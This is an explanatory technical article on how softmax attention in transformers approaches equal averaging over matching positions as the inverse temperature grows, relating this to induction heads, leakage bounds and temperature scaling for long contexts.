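# Hard-match attention as a limit of softmax attention: equal averaging over matches and induction-style copying in transformers

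## What are attention, softmax and an induction head?

Attention carries information from one place in a text to another inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. At each place in the text, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from that place and the places before it. The softmax function sets the weights by converting a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger weights. Hard-match attention is an idealisation in which every earlier place either matches or does not, the matches share the weight equally, and the rest get none. Softmax never quite reaches that state, but multiplying the scores by a large enough factor brings it as close as one likes.

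Hard-match attention is interesting mainly because of induction heads, which are attention heads in trained language models that find earlier copies of the current word and make the model more likely to predict whatever followed them. Hard-match attention that reads the words after the matches is an idealised induction head. Trained heads follow this pattern less exactly.

### Inside a transformer

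A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system, whose English–German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The same word can be split into tokens differently in different places, which affects anything based on matching. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which can be one token when a space comes before it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. From here on, a match means a match between tokens.

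Each token has a position, counted from the left. The model replaces the token with a vector, its embedding, and in the basic design adds a second vector that encodes the position. The resulting vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads that work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already at that position instead of overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream.

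After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at a position into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax over the vocabulary turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. An attention head also uses a softmax, but over positions in the text, so a head that puts two thirds of its weight on the token B does not necessarily give B a next-token probability of two thirds.

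Only attention moves information between positions, and a model can have many attention heads. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta used in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. We can still reason about a single head because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, each head can be treated as adding its own contribution to the residual stream independently. This is equivalent to the textbook description, which joins the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies the result by one large matrix.

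Models that generate text from left to right also use a causal mask, which stops each position from reading later positions. The mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could read the token it has to predict. A position can usually still read from itself.

### Scores, weights and the inverse temperature

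At each position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To read at one position, the head uses that position's query and the keys and values of the positions it can read from. The score $s_i$ of position $i$ is the dot product of that query with the key at $i$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in a key.

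Vaswani and colleagues added the division to keep scores from growing with the number of components in the vectors. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the original transformer's 64 components per head, a typical dot product would have a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by 8 reduces it to about 1. They suspected that very large scores would push softmax into a region where the gradients a network learns from are extremely small, which is also where the hard limit lies.

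The weight on position $i$, and the output of the head, are then

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta s_j)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the value at position $i$ and the sums run over every position that the mask leaves open. It pays to keep the words "score" and "weight" apart, as Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, do: scores go into the softmax and weights come out. The name "match score" below refers to the score that a head gives an earlier position, which in the ideal case is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

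The factor β is called the inverse temperature. Many papers write the same formula with a temperature τ = 1/β, so a low temperature in those papers means a large β here. The name comes from statistical physics. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) traces softmax back to Boltzmann's distribution of the 1860s, in which temperature controls how random a physical system is.

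Take three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1 their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At β = 3 they are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. At β = 0 the scores stop mattering and each position gets a third. The pattern is easier to see in the ratio of two weights, where the sum in the denominator cancels:

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \exp\big(\beta (s_i - s_j)\big).$$

The softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. A larger β magnifies these differences, but equal scores still get equal weights. No weight reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

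A standard transformer has no separate parameter β, so β would be 1 in the formula above. But the scores can still grow, because multiplying all queries and keys by a common factor c multiplies every score by c², as a corollary in *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a related architecture, states. Doubling the length of both therefore has the same effect as setting β to 4. In a trained model, β describes the size of the learned weights, so training could raise β without anyone choosing to.

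### Where a head reads and what it writes

The output formula combines weights and values, which come from different parts of the head. Elhage and colleagues based their method on this separation. The query and key matrices act only as a product, and this product, which they call the query-key circuit, determines the weights. The value matrix and the output matrix (which writes a head's result back to the residual stream) also act only as a product, the output-value circuit, which determines what effect a position has once a head reads from it.

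Part of the evidence that this describes what the model actually does is a kind of mistake it makes. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" by attending to "keep". Attending to "keep" favors the same next words whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the head must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such unwanted continuations in the one-layer models they analyzed.

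For hard matching, showing that a head spreads its weight equally over the matches requires evidence only about the query-key circuit. Showing that it then predicts the tokens it reads also requires evidence about the output-value circuit, because a head could match perfectly and still write something unrelated to those tokens, or even lower their probability.

### Induction heads

An induction head attends from the current token to the tokens that came directly after earlier occurrences of that token, which researchers call prefix matching. It then raises the logits of the tokens it attends to, which researchers call copying. If a text contains A B and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token.

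Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, named these heads in December 2021, after finding them in small transformers with two layers and no feed-forward networks. They later said they had been vague about the definition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined the heads by the two behaviours, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. This is a demanding test because the model can't rely on what it has learned about which words usually follow which. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning: B followed A before, so B will probably follow A again.

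Crosbie and Shutova illustrate the behaviour with a text in which "vintage cars" occurs early and "vintage" appears again later. At the second "vintage", the head attends to "cars", the token directly after the match, rather than to the matching "vintage" itself, and promotes "cars" as the next word. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has already marked each position with the token before it.

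This definition does not specify how a head divides its weight among several matches, and the usual test barely addresses this. Crosbie and Shutova, for example, repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and averaged the attention from each token to the successors of its earlier copies. By the fourth repeat, a token normally has three earlier copies, all with the same successor. A head would therefore promote the same token whether it averaged over all three, read only the first or read only the latest.

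### A sequence in which the matches disagree

We can tell these possibilities apart only in a context where the same token has been followed by different tokens. A short example is A B A B A C A. The current token is the A at position 7, and the earlier As were followed by B, B and C.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A | C | A |
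| Token before it | none | A | B | A | B | A | C |
| Ideal match score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores of 1 fall on positions 2, 4 and 6, since the token before each is an A. An induction head could reasonably predict B, which followed A more often, predict C, which followed A more recently, or divide the probability between them in proportion to the counts. Which of these it does depends on how it handles the three equal scores.

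### Two meanings of "hard attention"

Theorists who study what transformers can compute often replace softmax with a simpler rule that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions. The rule has two versions, which differ only when positions tie for the highest score. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among the tied positions. In the example, it puts a third of the weight on each of positions 2, 4 and 6, so it reads B, B and C equally. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on one tied position, either the leftmost or the rightmost. In the example, it reads the B at position 2 if it breaks ties to the left, or the C at position 6 if it breaks them to the right.

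The literature uses "hard attention" for both the single-winner version and the equal-shares version. According to a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Hahn (2020) used it for the first and Pérez and colleagues (2021) for the second. Some authors call the equal-shares version "saturated" instead. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) does this and keeps "hard" for the single winner. Readers have to check the definition behind each theorem, because the side on which ties break can matter too. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, proved that transformers with finite precision and no position encodings can compute strictly less if they break ties only to the left than if they break them to the right.

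Softmax attention approaches the average-hard kind, not the other, as β grows, because equal scores have equal exponentials at every β. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) gives this as a bound. If m positions tie for the top score, none of them can get more than 1/m of the weight, so no value of β will make a softmax head give one of positions 2, 4 and 6 more weight than the others. Imitating hard attention that picks a single winner requires changing the scores. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a small term that depends on position, which breaks the tie.

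As the temperature approaches zero, softmax divides the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score. The lecture notes by Cotterell and colleagues state as a theorem that it selects the first of these positions, but the proof below the theorem works through two equal scores and correctly gets one half each. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) uses the equal-shares limit to replace average-hard attention in a transformer with softmax at a low enough temperature, where rounding removes the remaining difference. *ROSA-Tuning* (2026), which describes a method for handling long texts by matching, derives the limit for scores of exactly 0 and 1, the case in the table above.

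## Why does softmax with a yes-or-no match score become an equal average over the matches?

Suppose a head can read n positions and m of them match, with a score of 1 for each match and 0 for everything else. Softmax multiplies each score by β and takes the exponential, so a match adds $e^{\beta}$ to the denominator and a mismatch adds $e^{0} = 1$. The weights are

$$w_{\text{match}} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{m e^{\beta} + n - m}, \qquad w_{\text{mismatch}} = \frac{1}{m e^{\beta} + n - m}.$$

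Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{\beta}$ gives $1/(m + (n-m)e^{-\beta})$. If there is at least one match, then as β grows, $e^{-\beta}$ shrinks to zero and the weight on each match tends to 1/m. The weight on each mismatch tends to 0 because its denominator grows without bound. The head's output therefore tends to the plain average of the m matched values.

*ROSA-Tuning*, from February 2026, states this result as Theorem 2 and proves it in Appendix B. The algebra is elementary, and other papers had already proved the more general fact about softmax behind it. The theorem's contribution is to treat the scores as a match test. The paper uses the theorem to argue that a separate module can find the relevant positions while ordinary attention does the weighting. The proof uses only the 1s and 0s that the test produces, so it works for any yes-or-no test, including one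 that compares whole strings instead of single tokens.

The scores don't have to be 1 and 0. If every match scores a and every mismatch scores a lower number b, the same formulas hold with β(a − b) in place of β, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

### The weights in the running example

In A B A B A C A, the final A can attend to seven positions, including its own. Positions 2, 4 and 6 match, so n = 7 and m = 3.

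| β | Weight on each match | Weight on each mismatch | Total on the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.224 | 0.082 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.038 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.002 | 99% |
| limit | 0.333 | 0 | 100% |

The exact figures depend on whether the sum includes the current position, though the limit is the same either way. *ROSA-Tuning* leaves that position out, which would make n equal to 6 here and raise the total at β = 2 from 85% to 88%.

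### The matches are equal at every β

The three matches in the table have equal weights in every row, not only in the last, because their scores are equal. Grouping the values into matches and mismatches gives an exact identity for the output:

$$\text{output} = p \cdot \bar v_{\text{match}} + (1-p)\cdot \bar v_{\text{mismatch}}, \qquad p = \frac{m e^{\beta}}{m e^{\beta} + n - m}.$$

Here $\bar v_{\text{match}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{mismatch}}$ are the plain averages of the values at the matches and mismatches, and p is the total attention weight on the matches. The remaining weight, 1 − p, falls on the mismatches and is called the leakage. The head's output is a mixture of the two averages, and β changes only the proportions. As β goes to infinity, the leakage goes to zero and the output approaches $\bar v_{\text{match}}$.

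The proportions are easiest to follow as odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{\beta}\,\frac{m}{n-m}.$$

At β = 0, the odds are the ratio of matches to mismatches, which is 3 to 4 in the example. Each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, so at β = 2 they are about 22 to 4.

The identity also gives the exact error at finite β. The output differs from the average over the matches by the leakage times the difference between the non-match and match averages, so the error is zero when those averages are equal.

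In the running example, the head reads B at positions 2 and 4 and C at position 6, while all four mismatches are As. At β = 2 it reads B with weight 0.565, C with 0.282 and A with 0.153. At β = 5 the weights are 0.661, 0.330 and 0.009. B gets twice the weight of C at both values, so even quite soft attention gives the right ratio between the successors, partly because every mismatch happens to be an A. If the text started with an extra C, that C would be a mismatch but would still get some weight, and at β = 2 the ratio of B to C would fall from 2 to about 1.76.

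If a head in a trained model gives one match more weight than another, it does so because their scores differ, not because β is small.

### From the matches to their successors

In the running example, the match scores are 1 at the successors, positions 2, 4 and 6. *ROSA-Tuning* starts one step earlier, with the matching tokens themselves, which for the final A are the As at positions 1, 3 and 5. Averaging their values would only give the head information about A, which it already has from the current token.

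The paper gets from matches to successors by shifting the values. It pairs each position i with the value from position i + 1, so the limit becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{matches}} v_{i+1}.$$

In the example, this is again the average of the values at positions 2, 4 and 6. Moving the values one place to the left gives the same average as moving the match scores one place to the right. A standard attention head takes the key and the value from the same position, so it can't shift the values alone. A transformer has to move the scores instead, which is why an induction head relies on an earlier head to record the previous token at each position.

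The final A in the text matches itself, but it has no successor yet for the shift to use. *ROSA-Tuning* therefore counts only earlier positions as matches and ignores any successor that falls outside the sequence. When a text ends in A A, the first A's successor is the current token. A standard head can read its own position, so it could use this as evidence that another A comes next.

### When the scores are not just 0 and 1

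The same argument works for any list of scores. *PENCIL* (2025) proves the general version as a lemma. Let M be the set of positions that share the highest score, and subtract that highest score from all the others, which leaves the weights unchanged. Every position in M now adds exactly 1 to the denominator. Every other position adds the exponential of a negative number times β, which goes to zero. So the weights tend to 1/|M| on the positions in M, where |M| is the number of them, and to 0 everywhere else. (In that paper β stands for the temperature itself, so the limit appears there as β going to zero.)

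Softmax tends to a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the maximum and 0 elsewhere, only if a single position has the highest score. Descriptions of softmax often omit this condition. For example, *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) contains a proof that softmax becomes less spread out as β grows. The proof begins with the statement that in the limit one score receives a probability of 1 and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, falls to zero. In the running example, which has three tied matches, the entropy falls from ln 7 (about 1.95) at β = 0 to about 1.15 at β = 5, and its limit is ln 3 (about 1.10) rather than zero.

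The main claim of that proof still holds without a unique maximum. The derivative of the entropy with respect to β is −β times the variance of the scores under the current weights. This derivative is negative for positive β unless all the scores are equal. Only the remark about the end point needs the maximum to be unique.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017) states the one-hot limit on the condition that the difference between two or more components is not too small. This is stricter than necessary for a fixed list of scores, where only an exact tie for the highest score prevents a one-hot limit. A small difference matters at finite β, where two almost equal scores still get almost equal weights.

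The assumption of a unique maximum probably often goes unstated because it is harmless in many settings. If scores are drawn from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero. But with a yes-or-no match score, any token that occurs several times produces a tie.

The limit also has to hold when attention layers are stacked, because an induction head reads the output of an earlier head. The usual argument, given by Yang and colleagues, is that the whole network should approach its average-hard version as the temperature falls, because a transformer is a composition of continuous functions and each softmax approaches average-hard attention. This argument skips a step, because average-hard attention is discontinuous at ties. A small error in the first layer could turn an exact tie in the second layer into a slightly higher score for one position, and a large β would then magnify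 the difference.

Their error bound for a single layer multiplies any error inherited from the previous layer by β. But the errors that softmax itself introduces shrink exponentially in β, so even after this multiplication they go to zero as β grows. The ties in later layers can therefore be treated as exact once β is large enough.

### Why the ties split evenly

The formulas show that tied positions get equal weights, but there is also a more general reason. Cotterell and colleagues prove that softmax solves an optimisation problem. Among all ways of dividing a total weight of 1 into shares $p_i$, the softmax weights are the ones that maximise

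$$\beta \sum_i p_i s_i + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

(They multiply H by the temperature instead, which is equivalent.) The sum in the first term is the expected score from picking position i with probability $p_i$. H(p) is the entropy, which is largest when all shares are equal and zero when one position has a share of 1.

With yes-or-no scores, the expected score is simply P, the total weight on the matches. Moving weight from one match to another leaves P unchanged, so only the entropy can decide how the matches divide it, and the entropy is highest when they divide it evenly. The same goes for the mismatches. That leaves only P to choose, by maximising

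$$\beta P + P\ln m + (1-P)\ln(n-m) - P\ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $P/(1-P) = e^{\beta} m/(n-m)$, the same odds as before.

The even split follows from symmetry, without any calculation. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which applies the same principle to the softmax over a vocabulary, notes that the objective is strictly concave and so has exactly one maximiser. If two positions have the same score, swapping their shares leaves the objective unchanged. If the maximiser gave them unequal shares, the swap would produce a second maximiser, so their shares must be equal.

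Without the entropy term, this argument fails. If the goal is only to maximise the expected score, the three matches in the example can have shares of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, or 1, 0 and 0, since all of these give an expected score of 1. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* makes the general point that the maximisation has a whole set of solutions when there are ties. The entropies of these three splits are about 1.10, 1.04 and 0, so with the entropy term the matches get equal shares at any finite β, and therefore also in the limit.

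The entropy term also explains why some weight always stays on the mismatches. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a share moves away from zero, so giving a mismatch a tiny share always adds more entropy than it takes away from the expected score. Cotterell and colleagues compare softmax with sparsemax, which picks the division of weight closest to the scores in squared distance and can assign exact zeros. If sparsemax receives β for every match and 0 for every mismatch, a short calculation shows that it gives each match exactly 1/m once β reaches 1/m, which is 1/3 in the running example. Sparsemax is not differentiable everywhere, which the lecture notes give as a reason it is less widely used.

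### What happens when nothing matches

The limit of 1/m is undefined when there are no matches (m = 0), and *ROSA-Tuning* explicitly excludes that case. The formula for the weights still works. Every score is 0 and stays 0 when multiplied by β, so every position gets weight 1/n and the head returns the average of everything it can read.

In the running example, this happens at position 6, where C first appears. A head at that position can read six tokens, and none of them follows an earlier C. Its output is half A, a third B and a sixth C. These are the token frequencies in the text so far, and they carry no information about what follows C.

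Later parts of the network may not be able to detect that this output is a failure. Softmax produces the same weights when every position matches as when none does, because the two cases differ only by a constant added to all scores, and raising β doesn't change this.

The problem comes up in practice when people build transformers by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs in the RASP language into transformer weights. RASP's basic attention operation selects positions with a yes-or-no test and averages their values. In one example, the values are 10, 20 and 30. A position that selects only the first value gets 10, and one that selects the first two gets 15. A position that selects nothing gets 0, whereas plain softmax would return the average of all three, 20.

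To get the 0, a Tracr model needs a special token at the start of every input. The compiled head gives this token a score of 0.5, between a mismatch and a match. In general, if an extra position has a score c and the n ordinary positions score 0 or 1, its weight is

$$w_{\text{extra}} = \frac{e^{c\beta}}{m e^{\beta} + (n-m) + e^{c\beta}}.$$

For any c strictly between 0 and 1, the extra position's weight tends to 0 if there is at least one match and to 1 if there is none. If its value is the zero vector, the head then adds nothing to the residual stream when there is no match. Another recognisable value could instead signal that there was no match.

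Both inequalities must be strict. An extra position with a score of 1 would tie with the matches and keep a share of 1/(m + 1) even in the limit. With a score of 0, it would be another mismatch and get a share of only 1/(n + 1) in a failed search.

The drawback is that the head needs a larger β, because with c = 1/2 the extra position scores only half a point above the mismatches and half a point below the matches. Adding such a position to the seven in the running example gives it 2.6% of the weight at β = 5. If none of the seven matched, it would get 64%, too little to signal clearly that there was no match. At β = 10, it would get 0.2% in the first case and 95% in the second.

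The extra position does not have to be a real token. One can add a term directly to the softmax denominator:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{\beta s_j}},$$

where b is a number that the head learns. This is equivalent to an extra position with a value of zero, and the weights on the real positions now add up to less than 1. With this term, adding a constant to every score does change the weights, so the head can respond differently when all positions match and when none does.

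One simple choice is b = 0, which adds 1 to the denominator. With match scores of 0 and 1, this changes almost nothing, because it has the same effect as one extra mismatch. It works if the scores lie on either side of zero, for example at 1/2 for a match and −1/2 for a mismatch. A learned b can adapt better, but it is fixed for each head. When nothing matches, n mismatches with a score of 0 still receive n/(n + $e^b$) of the weight, so the same b works less well in a longer text.

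OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, use a learned term of this kind in every attention head. Many trained models have no such term, and their heads often put the unused weight on the first token instead.

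## How large must the inverse temperature be, and can it be too large?

The answer depends first on how much leakage is acceptable. Suppose again that matches score 1 and mismatches score 0, and that at most a share ε of the weight may fall on mismatches. The leakage is $(n-m)/(me^{\beta}+n-m)$. Setting this to at most ε and solving for β gives

$$\beta \;\ge\; \ln\frac{(n-m)(1-\varepsilon)}{m\,\varepsilon}.$$

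With four matches and ε = 0.01, β must be about 10.1 in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 17.0 in a context of 1,000,000. The running example A B A B A C A, with three matches among seven positions, needs a β of only 4.9.

The bound is easier to read as a sum:

$$\beta \;\ge\; \ln\frac{n-m}{m} + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The term with ε depends on the tolerance and is about 4.6 for a leakage of 1% and 6.9 for 0.1%. The other term is the logarithm of the number of mismatches per match. A thousand times as many mismatches need an $e^{\beta}$ a thousand times larger, which adds only 6.9 to β. Doubling the number of matches lowers the required β by about 0.7. If the matches make up a fixed share of the text, its length hardly matters. For 1% leakage, 4,000 matches in a million tokens need the same β of 10.1 as four in a thousand. The required β is largest for a rare token in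 a long text, such as a name that occurs twice in a book.

If the gap between matches and mismatches is g instead of 1, the required β is the same expression divided by g. When the mismatches have different scores, using the gap between the matches and the highest-scoring mismatch as g gives a β that is large enough, though a smaller one may also work.

A head whose β stays fixed will therefore leak more as the text grows. The head with four matches and β = 10.1 leaks 1% at 1,000 tokens, but 91% at a million tokens if there are still four matches.

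### Why attention fades in long texts

Veličković and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about whole transformers in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. Let D be the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores after multiplication by β. The exponential in a weight's numerator is at most that of the highest score, and the denominator is at least n times the exponential of the lowest. This bounds every weight from above, and the reverse argument bounds it from below:

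$$\frac{e^{-D}}{n} \;\le\; w_i \;\le\; \frac{e^{D}}{n}.$$

If D stays bounded while n grows, every attention weight shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/n. Most of the theorem's proof is about showing that D stays bounded in an ordinary transformer. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward networks are continuous and map bounded regions to bounded regions, and attention only averages vectors, which keeps them within the same bounds. None of these bounds depends on the length of the text. So for a given trained model, one fixed bound on D holds for every head and every input, and all the attention weights must disperse as n grows.

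Dispersion in this sense can be harmless. If half the tokens in a text match, even a perfect average over them gives each one a weight that tends to zero as the text grows. Dispersion harms a matching head when the ratio of mismatches to matches keeps growing, because the weight then goes to the wrong positions.

How soon this happens depends exponentially on D. Veličković and colleagues measured D in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads and averaged 5.69. With D = 5.69, a head with four matches among 4,000 tokens can put at most 23% of its weight on them, even if every mismatch has the lowest score. With D = 14.78, such a head could keep leakage below 1% up to about 106,000 tokens. Most heads do something other than match tokens, so a low average isn't a failure, but it suggests that only the sharpest heads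 can get close to hard matching.

The same paper shows where sharpness has to come from. If y is the vector that produces the query and the $x_i$ are the vectors that produce the keys, then

$$D \;\le\; 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y\rVert\,\max_i \lVert x_i\rVert,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices stretch any vector. Transformers usually normalise the vectors just before this step, which holds their lengths roughly constant. A large D then requires large query and key matrices.

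In a direct test, the researchers trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. With items drawn from the same distribution at every size, it was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

Setting the temperature to zero after training can make results worse, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item, and a hard choice then gives the right one no weight. Veličković and colleagues propose a milder correction called adaptive temperature. It computes the entropy of a head's attention weights and uses a fitted polynomial to convert the entropy into a new β, which is never lower than the old one. To fit the polynomial, they took inputs on which the correct item did not have the highest score and found the temperature that gave it the most weight. Without retraining, this method raised accuracy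 from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. The improvement is statistically significant, but most of the accuracy loss remains.

They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks with the correction active, and this model did better than an ordinary fine-tuned copy on nearly all of them. They did not apply the correction to an already trained model for these tasks, because many of the numbers span several tokens, and a head that attends to such a number should not put all its weight on one token.

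Heads that average over matches raise the same difficulty. A perfect average over the three matches in the running example has an entropy of ln 3, so the fitted polynomial would multiply β by about 1.4. Entropy can be the same whether weight has leaked to mismatches or several matches rightly share it. The extra sharpening is harmless if the matches have exactly equal scores, but not if their scores differ slightly.

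### Raising β with the length of the text

Since the leakage bound grows with ln n, one can let β grow with ln n too. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, proposed multiplying every score by ln n. They used this scaling to build a transformer that recognises whether the first symbol of a string of any length is a 1. In a translation experiment, the scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

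With a gap of 1, this rule only just works. If β = ln n, each match adds n to the denominator, so a single match among n positions gets n/(2n − 1) of the weight, or about half, at any length. Four matches together get about 80%. For the leakage to vanish, β has to grow faster, as s ln n with s greater than 1, which makes the leakage roughly $n^{1-s}/m$.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, builds this factor into the model and lets each head learn its own s. If the highest score exceeds the next one by more than 1/s, its weight tends to 1 as the text grows. If all the scores lie within 1/s of each other, every weight tends to 0, so a head can still spread its attention widely when no score stands out. With four matches and a gap of 1, holding leakage at 1% requires an s of about 1.46 at 1,000 tokens. The same s would reduce leakage to about 0.04% at a million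 tokens, so a rule tuned on short texts can make attention sharper than needed on long ones.

Nakanishi chose the logarithm after an experiment in which a 162-million-parameter model learned a separate multiplier for every context length up to 1,024. The learned values were nearly linear in ln n. Models with the new softmax reached a training loss only about 0.008 lower than that of standard models. The difference was larger in a retrieval test, where the model had to recall a seven-digit number from somewhere in a long text. The new models often succeeded at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, every head in the standard model put negligible weight on the number.

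This comparison probably overstates the effect of sharpness. To extend the models to longer texts, Nakanishi changed a constant in their position encoding by a factor of 50 without further training, and the standard model then got worse even on short texts. Some of the new softmax's advantage may come from being less affected by that change. When Nakanishi swapped the new softmax into an already trained model, retrieval improved only partly, which suggests that the rest of the network has to adapt to sharper attention.

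Several production models scale attention with length. A survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), lists temperature scaling for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which accepts up to 10 million tokens. It lists YaRN, a method for extending a trained model to longer texts, for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. *TabICLv2* (2026), an open model that makes predictions from tables of data, also uses temperature scaling to counter the same fading of attention.

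These methods raise β by different amounts. Earlier Qwen models multiply the scores by ln n divided by the logarithm of the training length, which is a 15% increase for a model trained on 8,192 tokens that reads 32,768. YaRN multiplies both queries and keys by 1 + 0.1 ln r, where r is the new length divided by the old one. This multiplies the scores by the square of that factor, a 30% increase for r = 4. If β was just large enough at the training length, the leakage bound with four matches and ε = 0.01 requires an increase of only 11%.

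### Why theories give different growth rates

Theoretical papers also disagree about whether β should grow like the square root of ln n, like ln n, or like a power of n. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (May 2026), Hayase and Karakida trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how many scores lie close to the highest one.

Let N(t) be the number of positions whose score is within t of the maximum, including the maximum itself. At inverse temperature β, each of them adds at least $e^{-\beta t}$ to the denominator, relative to the top position. They can drown it out together if N(t) is large compared with $e^{\beta t}$. The critical β is therefore

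$$\Lambda = \sup_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

Hayase and Karakida prove that if β grows more slowly than Λ, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero. If β grows faster than Λ, a single position ends up with all the weight. They assume nothing about how the scores arise except that one position has the highest score. When the other n − 1 scores are all exactly g below the highest, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = g and Λ is ln n / g.

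With m exact matches tied at the top, Λ is infinite, because softmax gives them equal weight at every β. There is still a finite scale of β for suppressing the mismatches. An appendix to the paper defines a version of Λ that subtracts an allowance r from ln N(t), and setting r = ln m gives ln(n/m)/g. For large n, this is the length-dependent part of the leakage bound.

Other assumptions about the scores give other rates:

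| Scores | What happens near the top as n grows | Scale of β |
|---|---|---|
| One match, the rest lower by g | More competitors, all at distance g | ln n / g |
| m exact matches, the rest lower by g | More mismatches, all at distance g | ln(n/m) / g, to suppress mismatches |
| Independent Gaussian scores with variance 1 | Competitors crowd in slowly | √(2 ln n) |
| Random keys on a sphere in d dimensions | The nearest keys get ever closer to the query | $n^{2/(d-1)}$ |

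In the Gaussian case, the highest of n scores is near √(2 ln n), and the expected number of scores within t of that level is roughly $e^{t\sqrt{2\ln n}}$ for small t. Dividing the logarithm of this number by t gives √(2 ln n). The required β grows more slowly than with a fixed gap because the highest score rises with n.

In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) fix a query and place n keys independently at random on a sphere, with a positive density around the query. Softmax gives comparable weights to keys whose scores differ by no more than about 1/β. Keys that score within this margin of the maximum possible score lie within about $\beta^{-1/2}$ of the query, so their expected number is proportional to $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. This number stays constant if β grows like $n^{2/(d-1)}$.

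At that critical rate, a few of the nearest keys keep substantial weights, and those weights remain random however long the context gets. Below it, each weight goes to zero, and if β still grows, the head averages over an increasing number of keys near the query. Above it, the nearest key's weight approaches one. As the context grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, the critical β grows about 32-fold for d = 5 but only by about 25% for d = 64, while ln n doubles. If the keys lie on a lower-dimensional surface through the query, the critical rate depends on the surface's dimension instead of d.

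In these random models, β must be large enough to pick out the best key from others that are nearly as good. A head that averages over exact matches has an easier task, because it only has to separate one class of tokens from another. If its scores depend only on which token came before each position, a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many scores, so the gap between matches and non-matches can't shrink as the text gets longer. It then seems right for β to grow with the logarithm of the text length. This is less certain when the keys also carry information about position or meaning, because a longer text then has more chances to contain a near-match.

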